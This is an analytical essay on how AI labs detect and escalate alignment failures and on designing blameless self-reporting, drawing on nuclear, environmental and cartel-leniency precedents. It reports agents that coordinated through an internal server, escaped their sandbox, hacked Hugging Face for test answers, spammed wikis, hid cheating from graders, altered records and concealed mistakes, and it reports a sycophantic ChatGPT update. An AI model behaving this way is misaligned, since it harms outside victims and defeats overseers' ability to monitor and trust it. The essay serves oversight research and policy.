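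Smaller and less formal evidence suggests that some staff fear consequences milder than dismissal. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. So few interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that counting dismissals misses much of what worries people, such as a duller project or a slower promotion.

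AIWI is running a more careful survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI, and covers barriers to speaking up, available reporting channels and how companies evaluate concerns. It includes small questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report.

The survey will have its own problems. People who answer a questionnaire from a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, although the most frightened may not answer. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it hard to compare labs, and AIWI does not intend to rank the labs. In the instructions, AIWI also promises not to collect metadata, then explains that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect fake responses, which might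 lead a cautious engineer to stop filling it in.

Researchers can use a coin toss to ask about things that people will not admit even anonymously. Each respondent tosses a coin privately, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Suppose 200 engineers are asked "In the past year, did you break a safety rule and not report it?" and 120 say yes. About 100 of them should have tossed heads, so about 20 of the other 100, or 20%, were admitting it. Nobody can tell which engineers those were. The coin makes the estimate less precise, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 34%, so a lab with a few hundred engineers would need nearly all of them to take part.

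## How did recent alignment failures come to light?

Surveys depend on what staff are willing to say about themselves. Accounts of actual failures can show who saw the problem first, whom they told, how long the news took to reach someone who could act, and whether anyone kept quiet for fear of discipline. The fullest account concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The 54 days before OpenAI stopped the tests

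During training and later during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents turned an internal software server into a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since first sighting |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't | 0 |
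| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders open a security incident and take it offline | 40 |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | 42 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild the message board | 43 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
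| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an unknown attacker | 51 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert, and responders start stopping the tests | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | 56 |

The alert that made OpenAI stop the tests came 54 days after the first sighting. For Hugging Face, the more important figure is the 46 days OpenAI had to prevent the break-in.

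OpenAI doesn't say whom, if anyone, the internal team told in May. At least two groups inside the company had seen the message board by 5 July, the team in May and the on-call staff in June. But after 40 days, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating, though they were in the best position to use that information.

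The leaders' response in July was reasonable for an ordinary intrusion. They removed the exposed passwords, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control of the server and warned the company that makes the software. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. If the leaders had known that agents had been using the board since May to help one another get online, they might have waited more than two days to restart the tests.

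On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI asked it, as a worried customer, whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only by following up an alert about its systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that alert. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified the attacker without help.

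### Why the early warnings failed

The best-documented explanation is that OpenAI had not told its staff clearly enough which kinds of behaviour they had to escalate. It concedes that the agents' conduct did not clearly fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and it is now writing a list of triggers for escalation. The decision on 27 June fits this explanation well, because the alert came from a test in which agents were supposed to hack things, and on-call staff could easily have taken it as a sign that the test was working. Hospital staff made a similar judgement when they left injuries unreported because they saw them as known complications.

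Unclear ownership probably made this worse. Security staff handled the alerts, but judging the importance of agents talking to one another was more a job for alignment researchers. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve a restart. In its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in escalation "contributed to this incident" and that some early signals "should have" prompted an earlier response. In the technical report, published the same day, the company said only that these signals "could have" done so.

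A company has some reason to prefer these explanations, since a missing rule is less embarrassing than a manager who ignored a warning in order to save time. The quick restart on 7 July is consistent with pressure to keep research moving. But the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch date depended on it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both inadequate security controls and models that improved faster than expected. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training at considerable cost. This shows that it would slow down after a public accident, but we can infer little from it about what an on-call engineer thought managers wanted in June.

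OpenAI mentions neither fear nor discipline among the causes. Fear is an unlikely explanation for 27 June, because the on-call staff investigated and gave an answer, although it was wrong. No one seems to have had anything to confess, either. Many runs shared the same password for the server, and the programs that check models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, but OpenAI describes both as part of its setup, not as violations by an individual. The dismissals of October 2026 came too late to have silenced anyone in May.

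Fear may have affected how the team handled the May sighting, about which OpenAI has disclosed very little. The team may also have thought the behaviour was normal, told a manager who did nothing, or worried about holding up a training run. A company is unlikely to volunteer that its staff were afraid, particularly under legal scrutiny. In the week of the technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's outside lawyers had also retained some of the technical experts who investigated, an arrangement companies often use after a breach to bring experts' work under attorney-client privilege. This doesn't show that OpenAI hid anything, but it limits what outsiders can expect to learn.

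The technical report resembles one of Google's blameless postmortems in form. It has a detailed timeline, a list of causes and a plan, and it doesn't name the person who advised letting the test continue. Unlike Google's example, it doesn't name an owner for each fix.

### What METR and Redwood Research examined

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 records of agents at work, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

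Many of the agents tried to disguise their cheating, but mostly from the program that scored the test. They only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some tried to alter records of what they had done, but the investigators found no case of an agent changing the original transcripts. One agent openly reasoned that it was attacking an outside company, possibly beyond the scope of its task. The logs therefore contained the evidence, and a lab in this position needs people or programs to read them more than it needs confessions.

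The investigation can't explain why nobody acted sooner, because the agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour and excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The May sighting and the June alert also fell outside the dates covered. METR and Redwood took no payment, and Greenblatt called OpenAI's release of transcripts an excellent precedent.

Others doubted the investigation's independence. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI gave the three investigators only a few days at its offices. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR rely on the labs' goodwill for access. Their criticism matters most for the human side of the incident,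 where OpenAI's own account is almost the only evidence.

### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its plan for responding to safety incidents. The protocol has four parts:

1. A list of triggers, ranked by severity, that tells staff which behaviour they must escalate. Examples include agents trying to get around a boundary and agents in separate runs coordinating without permission.
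2. A procedure for assessing and passing on warnings, whether they come from a monitor or an employee.
3. A list of the teams that have to take part in the response.
4. A statement of who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

OpenAI now also expects staff to pause a run if they can't establish that an alert is false. In June, the test carried on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has connected the programs that check models' written reasoning to an alarm system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people on call then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false.

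The new rule might have stopped the June test, depending on what counts as a false alarm. The on-call staff correctly traced the activity to a hacking test. Under the new rule, someone could still mark the alert as false because a hacking test is bound to set off alarms. The list of triggers has to rule this out, for instance by stating that contact between agents in separate runs is always a real alert, even during a hacking test.

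Frequent false alarms would make that kind of reasoning more tempting. Suppose a lab's agents attempt a million tasks a month, and the monitor wrongly pages someone about one in 10,000. Staff will get 100 false alarms a month. If there are also two real alarms, 98% of pages will be false, and a tired engineer who assumes the next one is false will nearly always be right. A pause does less harm than an accident, but a lab that pauses 100 runs a month unnecessarily will be under pressure to loosen the rule.

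OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour after seeing what happened. But people had noticed similar behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. The monitors might also have caught the activity in May if they had been running then, but a lab can act on what its staff have seen without waiting for a better monitor.

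On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a separate procedure for telling the public about misaligned behaviour. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. If reviewers decide against disclosing a case, employees who disagree can take it to senior leadership.

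This gives staff a clear recipient for reports and a way to appeal. It would help people like the May team, who saw an agent misbehave and had apparently done nothing wrong themselves. But the published descriptions of these plans include no promise of leniency for employees who have to admit a violation to report a case.

The engineer who restarted a training run with the monitor off may even be in a worse position now. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, so switching a monitor off breaks a more important rule. If the penalty also rises and isn't reduced for self-reporting, the engineer has even less reason to confess.

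### The German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents spent about two months exchanging tips on DseWiki, a mostly inactive German programming site that anyone can edit. According to Business Today (2026), its moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June, and within two weeks the site was getting thousands of edits a week. For six weeks the moderator spent part of every evening deleting pages one at a time, while the agents made backups.

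The moderator saw the activity first but had no particular reason to connect it with a test at an AI lab. Two researchers made that connection in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, were searching the open web for signs of agents acting without permission. They found more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the user names suggested a link to OpenAI. Reuters published the story on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator noticed the first posts.

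Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it secret. Nolan added that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as evidence that staff had found the agents and shut them down.

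If they are right, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) goes too far in saying that no automated monitoring caught the activity. Something led OpenAI's staff to an obscure German website, and it could have been a monitor, a colleague or a complaint.

The wiki case also includes the closest thing to a documented allegation of pressure on staff. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. Nolan goes further than Seetharaman and Satter, writing that employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation "are false", which does not address the allegation about other people at the company.

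The four sources are anonymous, and people who lose an argument about how far to investigate may describe an ordinary disagreement as resistance. But the account doesn't depend on a single disappointed employee, and OpenAI's lawyers had an obvious reason to be cautious once Congress and state attorneys general were asking questions.

Even if the allegation is true, nobody was hiding their own mistake. Staff had found the agents and officials knew about them, but the information did not leave the company, much as news of the Uber breach went no further after Joe Sullivan told his chief executive. Immunity for people who confess would not have helped, because staff who wanted a wider inquiry needed protection from retaliation and someone outside the management chain to hear their case.

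OpenAI says it had put the two incidents in different categories. It had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. According to SiliconANGLE, the wiki looked like another example of misaligned behaviour already described in OpenAI's research. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since the same confusion about categories contributed to the failures in June and July. It is also convenient, because a company can avoid disclosing almost any embarrassing event by classifying it as an example of a well-known general problem. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European code OpenAI signed has reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

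Outsiders found more cases once people knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding other sites where agents had gathered. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an AI consultant, stresses that Wikimedia discovered this itself rather than hearing about it from OpenAI.

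### Cases that the labs disclosed themselves

OpenAI has also published failures that no outsider had exposed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is roughly how a lab should respond to a near miss. The failures came up in everyday use, so the people who saw them had little reason to feel responsible.

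With its new framework in September, OpenAI released reports on six further cases. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for passwords they had no permission to use and put files on public websites, among other things. One case was the use of the internal server as a message board. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both statements are exact, at least four months passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the earliest case. A lab can therefore take much longer to notice a problem than to escalate it, and a disciplinary policy affects only what people do after they notice.

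In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios, which doesn't report who noticed or how long it took. Given the timing, OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the other two companies to search their own records, or made it less embarrassing to publish what they already knew. In either case, the absence of similar announcements before July was poor evidence that no such incidents had happened.

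When one lab discloses a failure, it can encourage other labs to do the same, a little as an Etsy engineer who admits a mistake encourages colleagues to admit theirs. The effect may not last if the first company to disclose is subpoenaed and those that stay quiet are not.

### The testers who thought ChatGPT seemed off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, validating their doubts or anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI wanted a more helpful assistant and accidentally trained a sycophantic one, so this was an alignment failure, though a much less dramatic one than a break-in.

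Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI went ahead with the release, and in its own account a week later it called this the wrong decision.

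The testers didn't have to overcome a fear of discipline, because criticising the model was their job. Their warning also reached the right people in time, but it failed because OpenAI gave their vague doubts less weight than favourable numbers. As Kroll and colleagues warned, permission to raise a concern was not enough. OpenAI afterwards said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

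Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, so a lab that held back every update its testers doubted would release very little. To judge whether OpenAI was careless, one would need to know how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates and how often they were right.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and many noticed the flattery at once and complained publicly. The public doesn't see how agents behave in an internal test, so if a lab discounts its own staff's doubts about them, it may be a long time before anyone else raises the problem.

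### Who noticed first

People discovered the cases in different ways. The table lists the May sighting, the June alert and the break-in at Hugging Face separately because different people noticed each one.

| Failure | Who noticed first | What happened next | Did fear of discipline play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on the internal message board, May 2026 | Staff | Leaders of the July response still did not know 40 days later | OpenAI doesn't mention it |
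| The same activity during a hacking test, June | Automated monitor | On-call staff advised continuing the test | OpenAI doesn't mention it |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Outside victim | OpenAI connected it to its agents four days after the victim's disclosure | OpenAI doesn't mention it |
| Agents on the German wiki, from May | Outside victim, who saw only spam; outside researchers later identified the agents | Journalists published the story after 94 days | Sources allege internal pressure, and OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged investigation |
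| Agents on Wikimedia's sites | Outside victim | Wikimedia published its findings | No evidence either way |
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI, during internal use | OpenAI paused access | OpenAI doesn't mention it |
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Staff testers | OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it | Unlikely, since the testers spoke up |
| Hacks by Anthropic's and Meta's models | Not reported | Both companies disclosed them after OpenAI's case | No evidence either way |

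Outside victims account for three of the eight rows, more than any other group. They are probably overrepresented, because a lab can keep quiet about a problem that its own monitor or staff caught early, while a victim can publish even if the lab objects.

The table is even less reliable as a guide to how often fear keeps people silent. Even if the first seven rows were independent cases picked at random from all failures at AI labs, and fear had played no part in any of them, it could still play a part in as many as 35% of all failures by the usual 95% standard. The cases are neither random nor independent, since several belong to the same chain of events and all seven concern one company. More importantly, the table can't include near misses that engineers successfully hid out of fear.

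A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible. In the Hugging Face incident, a lab lost an early warning, though nobody has admitted to hiding it. With the ChatGPT update, managers heard a warning in time and overruled it. A lab that adopted blameless reporting and changed nothing else could still have both problems.

These cases cannot be used to compare disciplinary policies, because OpenAI has not published how it treated the staff involved or whether its approach changed between incidents. Labs could make such comparisons possible by including in every incident report how long staff took to escalate the problem and which disciplinary rules were in force at the time.

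## Can a lab discipline violations and still hear about near misses?

Several American regulators punish violations and still learn about many of them from the offenders, because they greatly reduce penalties for those who come forward. Most of these regulators offer the reduction to companies, whereas a lab would have to offer it to its own staff and decide whose conduct deserves it.

### Discounts for nuclear plants and factories

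The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts violations at nuclear plants into four levels of severity. For a violation at the lowest level, a plant with an approved programme for correcting its own problems normally gets a "non-cited violation". Inspectors record what happened, but the plant doesn't have to send a formal reply. To qualify, the plant must fix the problem within a reasonable time, and the violation must not be wilful. Plants without an approved programme get this treatment only if they found the violation themselves.

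The NRC can fine a plant for more serious violations. For a first one that was not wilful, it looks only at how well the plant corrected the problem. If the plant has had another serious case in roughly the past two years, it also matters who found the problem:

| | Prompt, thorough correction | Poor correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plant gets credit for finding the violation | No fine | Standard fine |
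| Plant gets no credit | Standard fine | Double fine |

The NRC normally gives a plant credit for finding a problem before it causes an event, even if the plant missed earlier chances to find it. A lab could treat its staff the same way. Someone who saw agents using a message board in May and thought nothing of it could report it in June without being held responsible for the delay. But if a plant knows about a fairly serious violation and doesn't act on it, the NRC can fine the plant for each day the violation continues.

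The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides a fine into two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and the other on what the company gained by breaking the law. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing*, which took effect in May 2000, a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part. Among other things, it must find the violation voluntarily, disclose it within 21 days, correct it and not be a repeat offender. The agency can still collect the company's gains, according to EPA's *Compliance Incentives*, and it excludes cases of serious harm from the policy.

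The EPA regularly reduced fines for companies that reported their own violations even before 1995, when it adopted its first policy of doing so. The policy made the reduction predictable. A lab whose managers are usually lenient, but don't say so in advance, could make the same improvement by stating its policy.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions*, a 2008 study of the EPA's policy, that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The reporting model predicts both effects. In a later study, they found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better. That result is weaker evidence for the policy, because companies that choose to confess may have been improving anyway.

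### Cartel leniency

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has promised not to prosecute the first member to confess if no investigation has begun and the company meets other conditions. The promise also covers the company's employees if they admit their part and cooperate, so it protects individuals more than the nuclear and environmental policies do.

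Because hidden cartels can't be counted, the economist Nathan Miller estimated the effect of leniency from the cartels that were discovered. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), he reasoned that if leniency exposes cartels, discoveries should jump as soon as it begins. If it also discourages companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels remain to find. Twenty years of American cases showed both changes. Miller estimated that leniency cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%.

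These figures depend on the assumptions in Miller's model, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s may have contributed. But they are the best evidence here that leniency for confessing can reduce violations as well as reveal them. A lab could look for the same pattern after it introduces protection for self-reports. Reports should rise at first and then fall as the lab fixes the problems reported. But reports would also fall if staff lost interest in making them, so the lab would still need auditors to check the logs.

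Cartel leniency works largely because each member fears that another will confess first. The engineer who restarted the training run has no accomplice who might do so. When several people know about a shortcut, a lab could in theory protect only the first to report it, but colleagues who race to report one another won't work well together afterwards. The lab would do better to protect everyone who comes forward.

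### How a company's discount can hurt its staff

The NRC can make an exception to its rule on wilful violations if the culprit was a low-level employee acting alone, without any failure of supervision. The company must have found the violation, promptly told the NRC, and taken action that showed other staff how serious the matter was, "thereby creating a deterrent effect". The obvious way to create one is to discipline the employee. A company can therefore earn leniency by punishing an employee who confessed, and an AI regulator that copied this rule would give labs the same motive.

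The EPA's deadline works better for employees. EHS Daily Advisor explains that the 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. If an engineer keeps quiet for a month, the company loses its discount, so it has a reason to make it safe to confess early. But the policy doesn't require the company to forgive anybody. The EPA (1995) offered the incentives to "companies or public agencies" when it introduced them.

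### Reason's culpability test

A lab that wants to treat mistakes leniently and still discipline recklessness needs a way to tell them apart. James Reason set out a test in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. It runs through these questions:

1. Did the person intend the act, and did they intend the harm? Someone who intended both has committed sabotage or something like it.
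2. Was the person impaired by alcohol or drugs? If so, a medical reason for taking the substance counts in their favour.
3. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, was the rule available, clear, correct and workable? Breaking a good rule may be reckless. If the rule was bad, the organisation brought about the violation.
4. Would a colleague with similar skills have done the same in the same circumstances? If so, the error is blameless. If not, the investigator asks whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error before considering negligence.
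5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history doesn't turn a blameless error into a culpable one, but it suggests that the person needs training or counselling.

Reason asks the fourth question only about people who did not knowingly break a rule. A lab should ask it about shortcuts too, because when everybody takes the same shortcut, the rule is probably at fault.

Sidney Dekker objects that tests like this make a judgement look like a measurement. People can disagree about whether a rule was workable or what a colleague would have done, and someone with more power than the employee usually decides. Investigators who know how events turned out also tend to think the danger was obvious. Dekker therefore cares more about who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct than about where it lies.

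He is right about this, but a lab can't avoid the problem by refusing to draw a line. If it has no test, the engineer's manager will still decide, in private and after the event. That manager may have left Friday evenings without cover, and so have an interest in finding that the rule was workable. A panel of engineers from other teams, with a chair from outside the management line, would be a better choice because its members would know more about how people really restart runs and have less of a stake in the outcome.

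The lab could also have the panel answer the questions before it learns the outcome, and could publish past decisions without names. An engineer unsure whether to report could then look up a similar case. Panels can still be too kind to friends or too harsh on rivals, so the employee should be able to appeal.

### Three cases

Here is how the test applies to the engineer, to OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, and to Jasmine Wang's email, taking her own account as true:

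| Question | Engineer's restart | On-call advice of 27 June | Wang's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend the act? | Yes | Yes | No, she clicked by accident |
| Did they intend harm? | No | Nothing suggests it | No |
| Were they impaired? | Perhaps tired | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Did they knowingly break a workable rule? | Yes for the monitor, arguable for the approval | Apparently not | No |
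| Would a colleague have done the same? | Depends on the team's habits | Probably | Probably, sooner or later |
| Result | Coach, unless there had been a warning | Blameless error | Blameless error |

The engineer broke two rules, and the test gives a different result for each. The approval rule was unworkable if nobody else could approve the restart and the run could not wait. But a crashed run does no harm while it is stopped, so if waiting until Monday would only have meant losing a weekend of computing, the rule was workable, though annoying.

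Switching off the monitor is harder to excuse, because the monitor was slow but worked. If colleagues do the same every month and managers know, the lab should coach the engineer and fix the monitor. If the engineer knew that an agent had already tried to get out, switching it off was reckless.

OpenAI says the on-call staff traced June's alert to agents that were using a server as a message board and a "network pivot", a stepping stone to other machines. No published rule required the staff to stop the test. The fair way to judge the advice is to compare it with what other security specialists would have said. They could easily have made the same judgement about a hacking test, so the advice passes. The lab's remedy is to put an alignment researcher on call as well.

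What the staff knew could change that result. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the evening before, and responders found an unauthorised account there on 5 July. If the on-call staff had already seen the account on 27 June, fewer of their colleagues would have let the test continue. If a manager had told them to keep the test running, much of the responsibility would shift to the manager. OpenAI does not report that either happened.

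According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang could not remove her access to the executive's inbox or log out of it herself. Anyone in that position might eventually open the wrong message, so by this account the lab should thank her for reporting it and fix the access.

Forlini reported that OpenAI alleges a wider pattern of misconduct. The result for the email would change if records showed that Wang knew whose message it was before she opened it, or that she copied or forwarded what she read. Evidence of other violations would not change it. Other violations could still have given OpenAI good grounds for dismissing her, but each would need to be tested separately.

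### What existing proposals offer

Most proposals for AI incident reporting deal with what companies should tell governments or one another. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 96% agreed that developers of advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to suitable government bodies and other developers, according to a collection of proposals by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues.

The collection also includes a near-miss reporting scheme that Kris Shrishak adapted from aviation. He wants reports to be voluntary, confidential and easy to file. Reporters would get proof of submission and limited immunity from fines, and a trusted third party, not a regulator, would hold the database. A lab could use nearly all of this internally.

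Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add an incentive for companies, which would receive safety information from other developers only if they contributed their own. A lab would then have more reason to want candid reports from its staff, since it can't contribute information it doesn't have.

Wei and Heim find a consensus in the safety literature that organisations shouldn't punish people who report their own near misses, on the grounds that nobody was harmed. The conclusion is mostly sound, but the reason is poor, because good luck doesn't make an act less reckless. A better reason is that the lab needs the information, and that need also justifies some leniency after an accident.

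### Designing a reporting system for a lab

A US pilot has 10 days to report a violation and a US company has 21, but an AI agent can use an open route within minutes. So a lab might ask for a first message within 24 hours and accept the details later. The 24 hours should start when the employee notices the problem, which for the engineer is Monday morning.

The penalty should rise only slightly after the deadline. On a scale where dismissal counts as 10, the engineer in the reporting model expects a penalty of 1 for staying silent. The lab could set the penalty at 0.2, equivalent to an awkward conversation, for a report within a day and at 0.4 for a later one. Someone who misses the deadline would then still have a reason to report. If the penalty jumped to 10 instead, everyone who had missed the deadline would keep quiet. The reduced penalty can end once investigators have traced the event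 to the person without that person's help.

The protection should exclude people who delete or falsify records, lie to investigators or deliberately pass secrets to outsiders. Reckless conduct needs more thought, because a lab also wants to hear about the most dangerous acts. The lab could still penalize reckless acts but promise not to use the report as evidence, much as NASA's aviation system does with deliberate violations.

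Protection for people who report their own mistakes should cover accidental leaks. The US Department of Energy gives its contractors incentives to find and promptly report their own security lapses, even when classified information is involved. An AI lab can surely do the same for an engineer who posts a password by mistake.

An engineer's self-report should go to someone outside their management line. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government body needs if companies are to report to it: good information security, technical competence, the capacity to act and independence. These qualities also matter for a recipient inside the lab. The engineer's manager may have the first three but isn't independent, and an outside hotline, though independent, can't stop a training run.

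The lab could split the handling of reports between two groups. An on-call team would receive the description of the hazard at once and could pause the run. A small office that answers to the board would keep the reporter's name and decide whether the protection applies, and nobody could open a disciplinary case about the same events without the office's agreement. The office would need enough staff to handle the volume of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events, so a lab that would otherwise have one accident a year might get about six reports a week.

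The lab would still pay the office's staff. In aviation, unions help to run the airlines' reporting programmes, but Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost no unions. Outside auditors could fill part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview a lab's staff, assess its safety culture periodically and do extra reviews after serious incidents. An auditor could ask people who had reported their own violations what happened to them afterwards.

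A list of triggers for escalation helps staff who aren't sure whether what they saw was serious. It also makes reporting less personal, since an engineer who follows a mandatory rule isn't accusing anyone. The list should cover human actions, such as disabling a monitor, as well as agents' behaviour.

Exemptions from reporting need particular care. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies kept quiet even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. If a lab exempted anything that happens during a hacking test, its staff could ignore another alert like the one in June.

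Staff also need written rules on what they may tell outside evaluators, as Korbak and colleagues recommended. The need has grown since they left OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thought the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive. Even with restricted access, employees will talk to evaluators more often and could say too much.

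The rules should list what staff can share freely, what needs approval, and who can give it on a weekend. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or giving auditors AI-generated summaries. Under such an arrangement, the engineer could have asked an evaluator about the weekend's logs without sending anyone a file.

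Finally, a lab should tell people what happened as a result of their reports. A well-designed scheme can still fail if people doubt that it achieves anything, as NASA's confidential scheme for American railways shows. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined, and that some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A lab could give each reporter a dated receipt at once and an answer within two weeks, even if it decided to change nothing. The receipt would let an employee claim the protection after a change of manager.

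### Does immunity invite carelessness?

If confessing carries no penalty, a shortcut can be worth taking. The EPA addresses this by taking back what the offender gained. Suppose the restart was worth 0.5 to the engineer because it produced results over the weekend. The lab could discard those results and repeat the run with the monitor on. With the 0.2 penalty for a prompt report, the engineer would then lose 0.7 in total, which is more than the shortcut was worth. Reporting is still better than staying silent, even after the deadline, when the total loss is 0.9.

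Limiting leniency for repeat offenders also helps. The EPA and the FAA both deny full leniency to people or companies that keep breaking the rules. A lab should limit leniency only when someone repeats the same shortcut. Otherwise, an engineer who reported one kind of mistake last year would have a reason to hide a different one this year.

The lab should be more cautious about copying the EPA's exclusion of serious harm. On Monday morning the engineer doesn't know whether the agent damaged anything. If the protection disappears whenever harm turns up later, reporting is a gamble, and the risk is greatest in the cases the lab most needs to hear about. The lab can base penalties on recklessness, regardless of the outcome.

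### Reports in lawsuits

If a company loses control of an agent, the victims may sue, and their lawyers can demand internal documents. A candid report in which an engineer writes "I turned the monitor off" would help their case. The lawyers can also demand the logs, which often already contain the damaging facts, but the report adds what the engineer knew and why the lab's rules failed.

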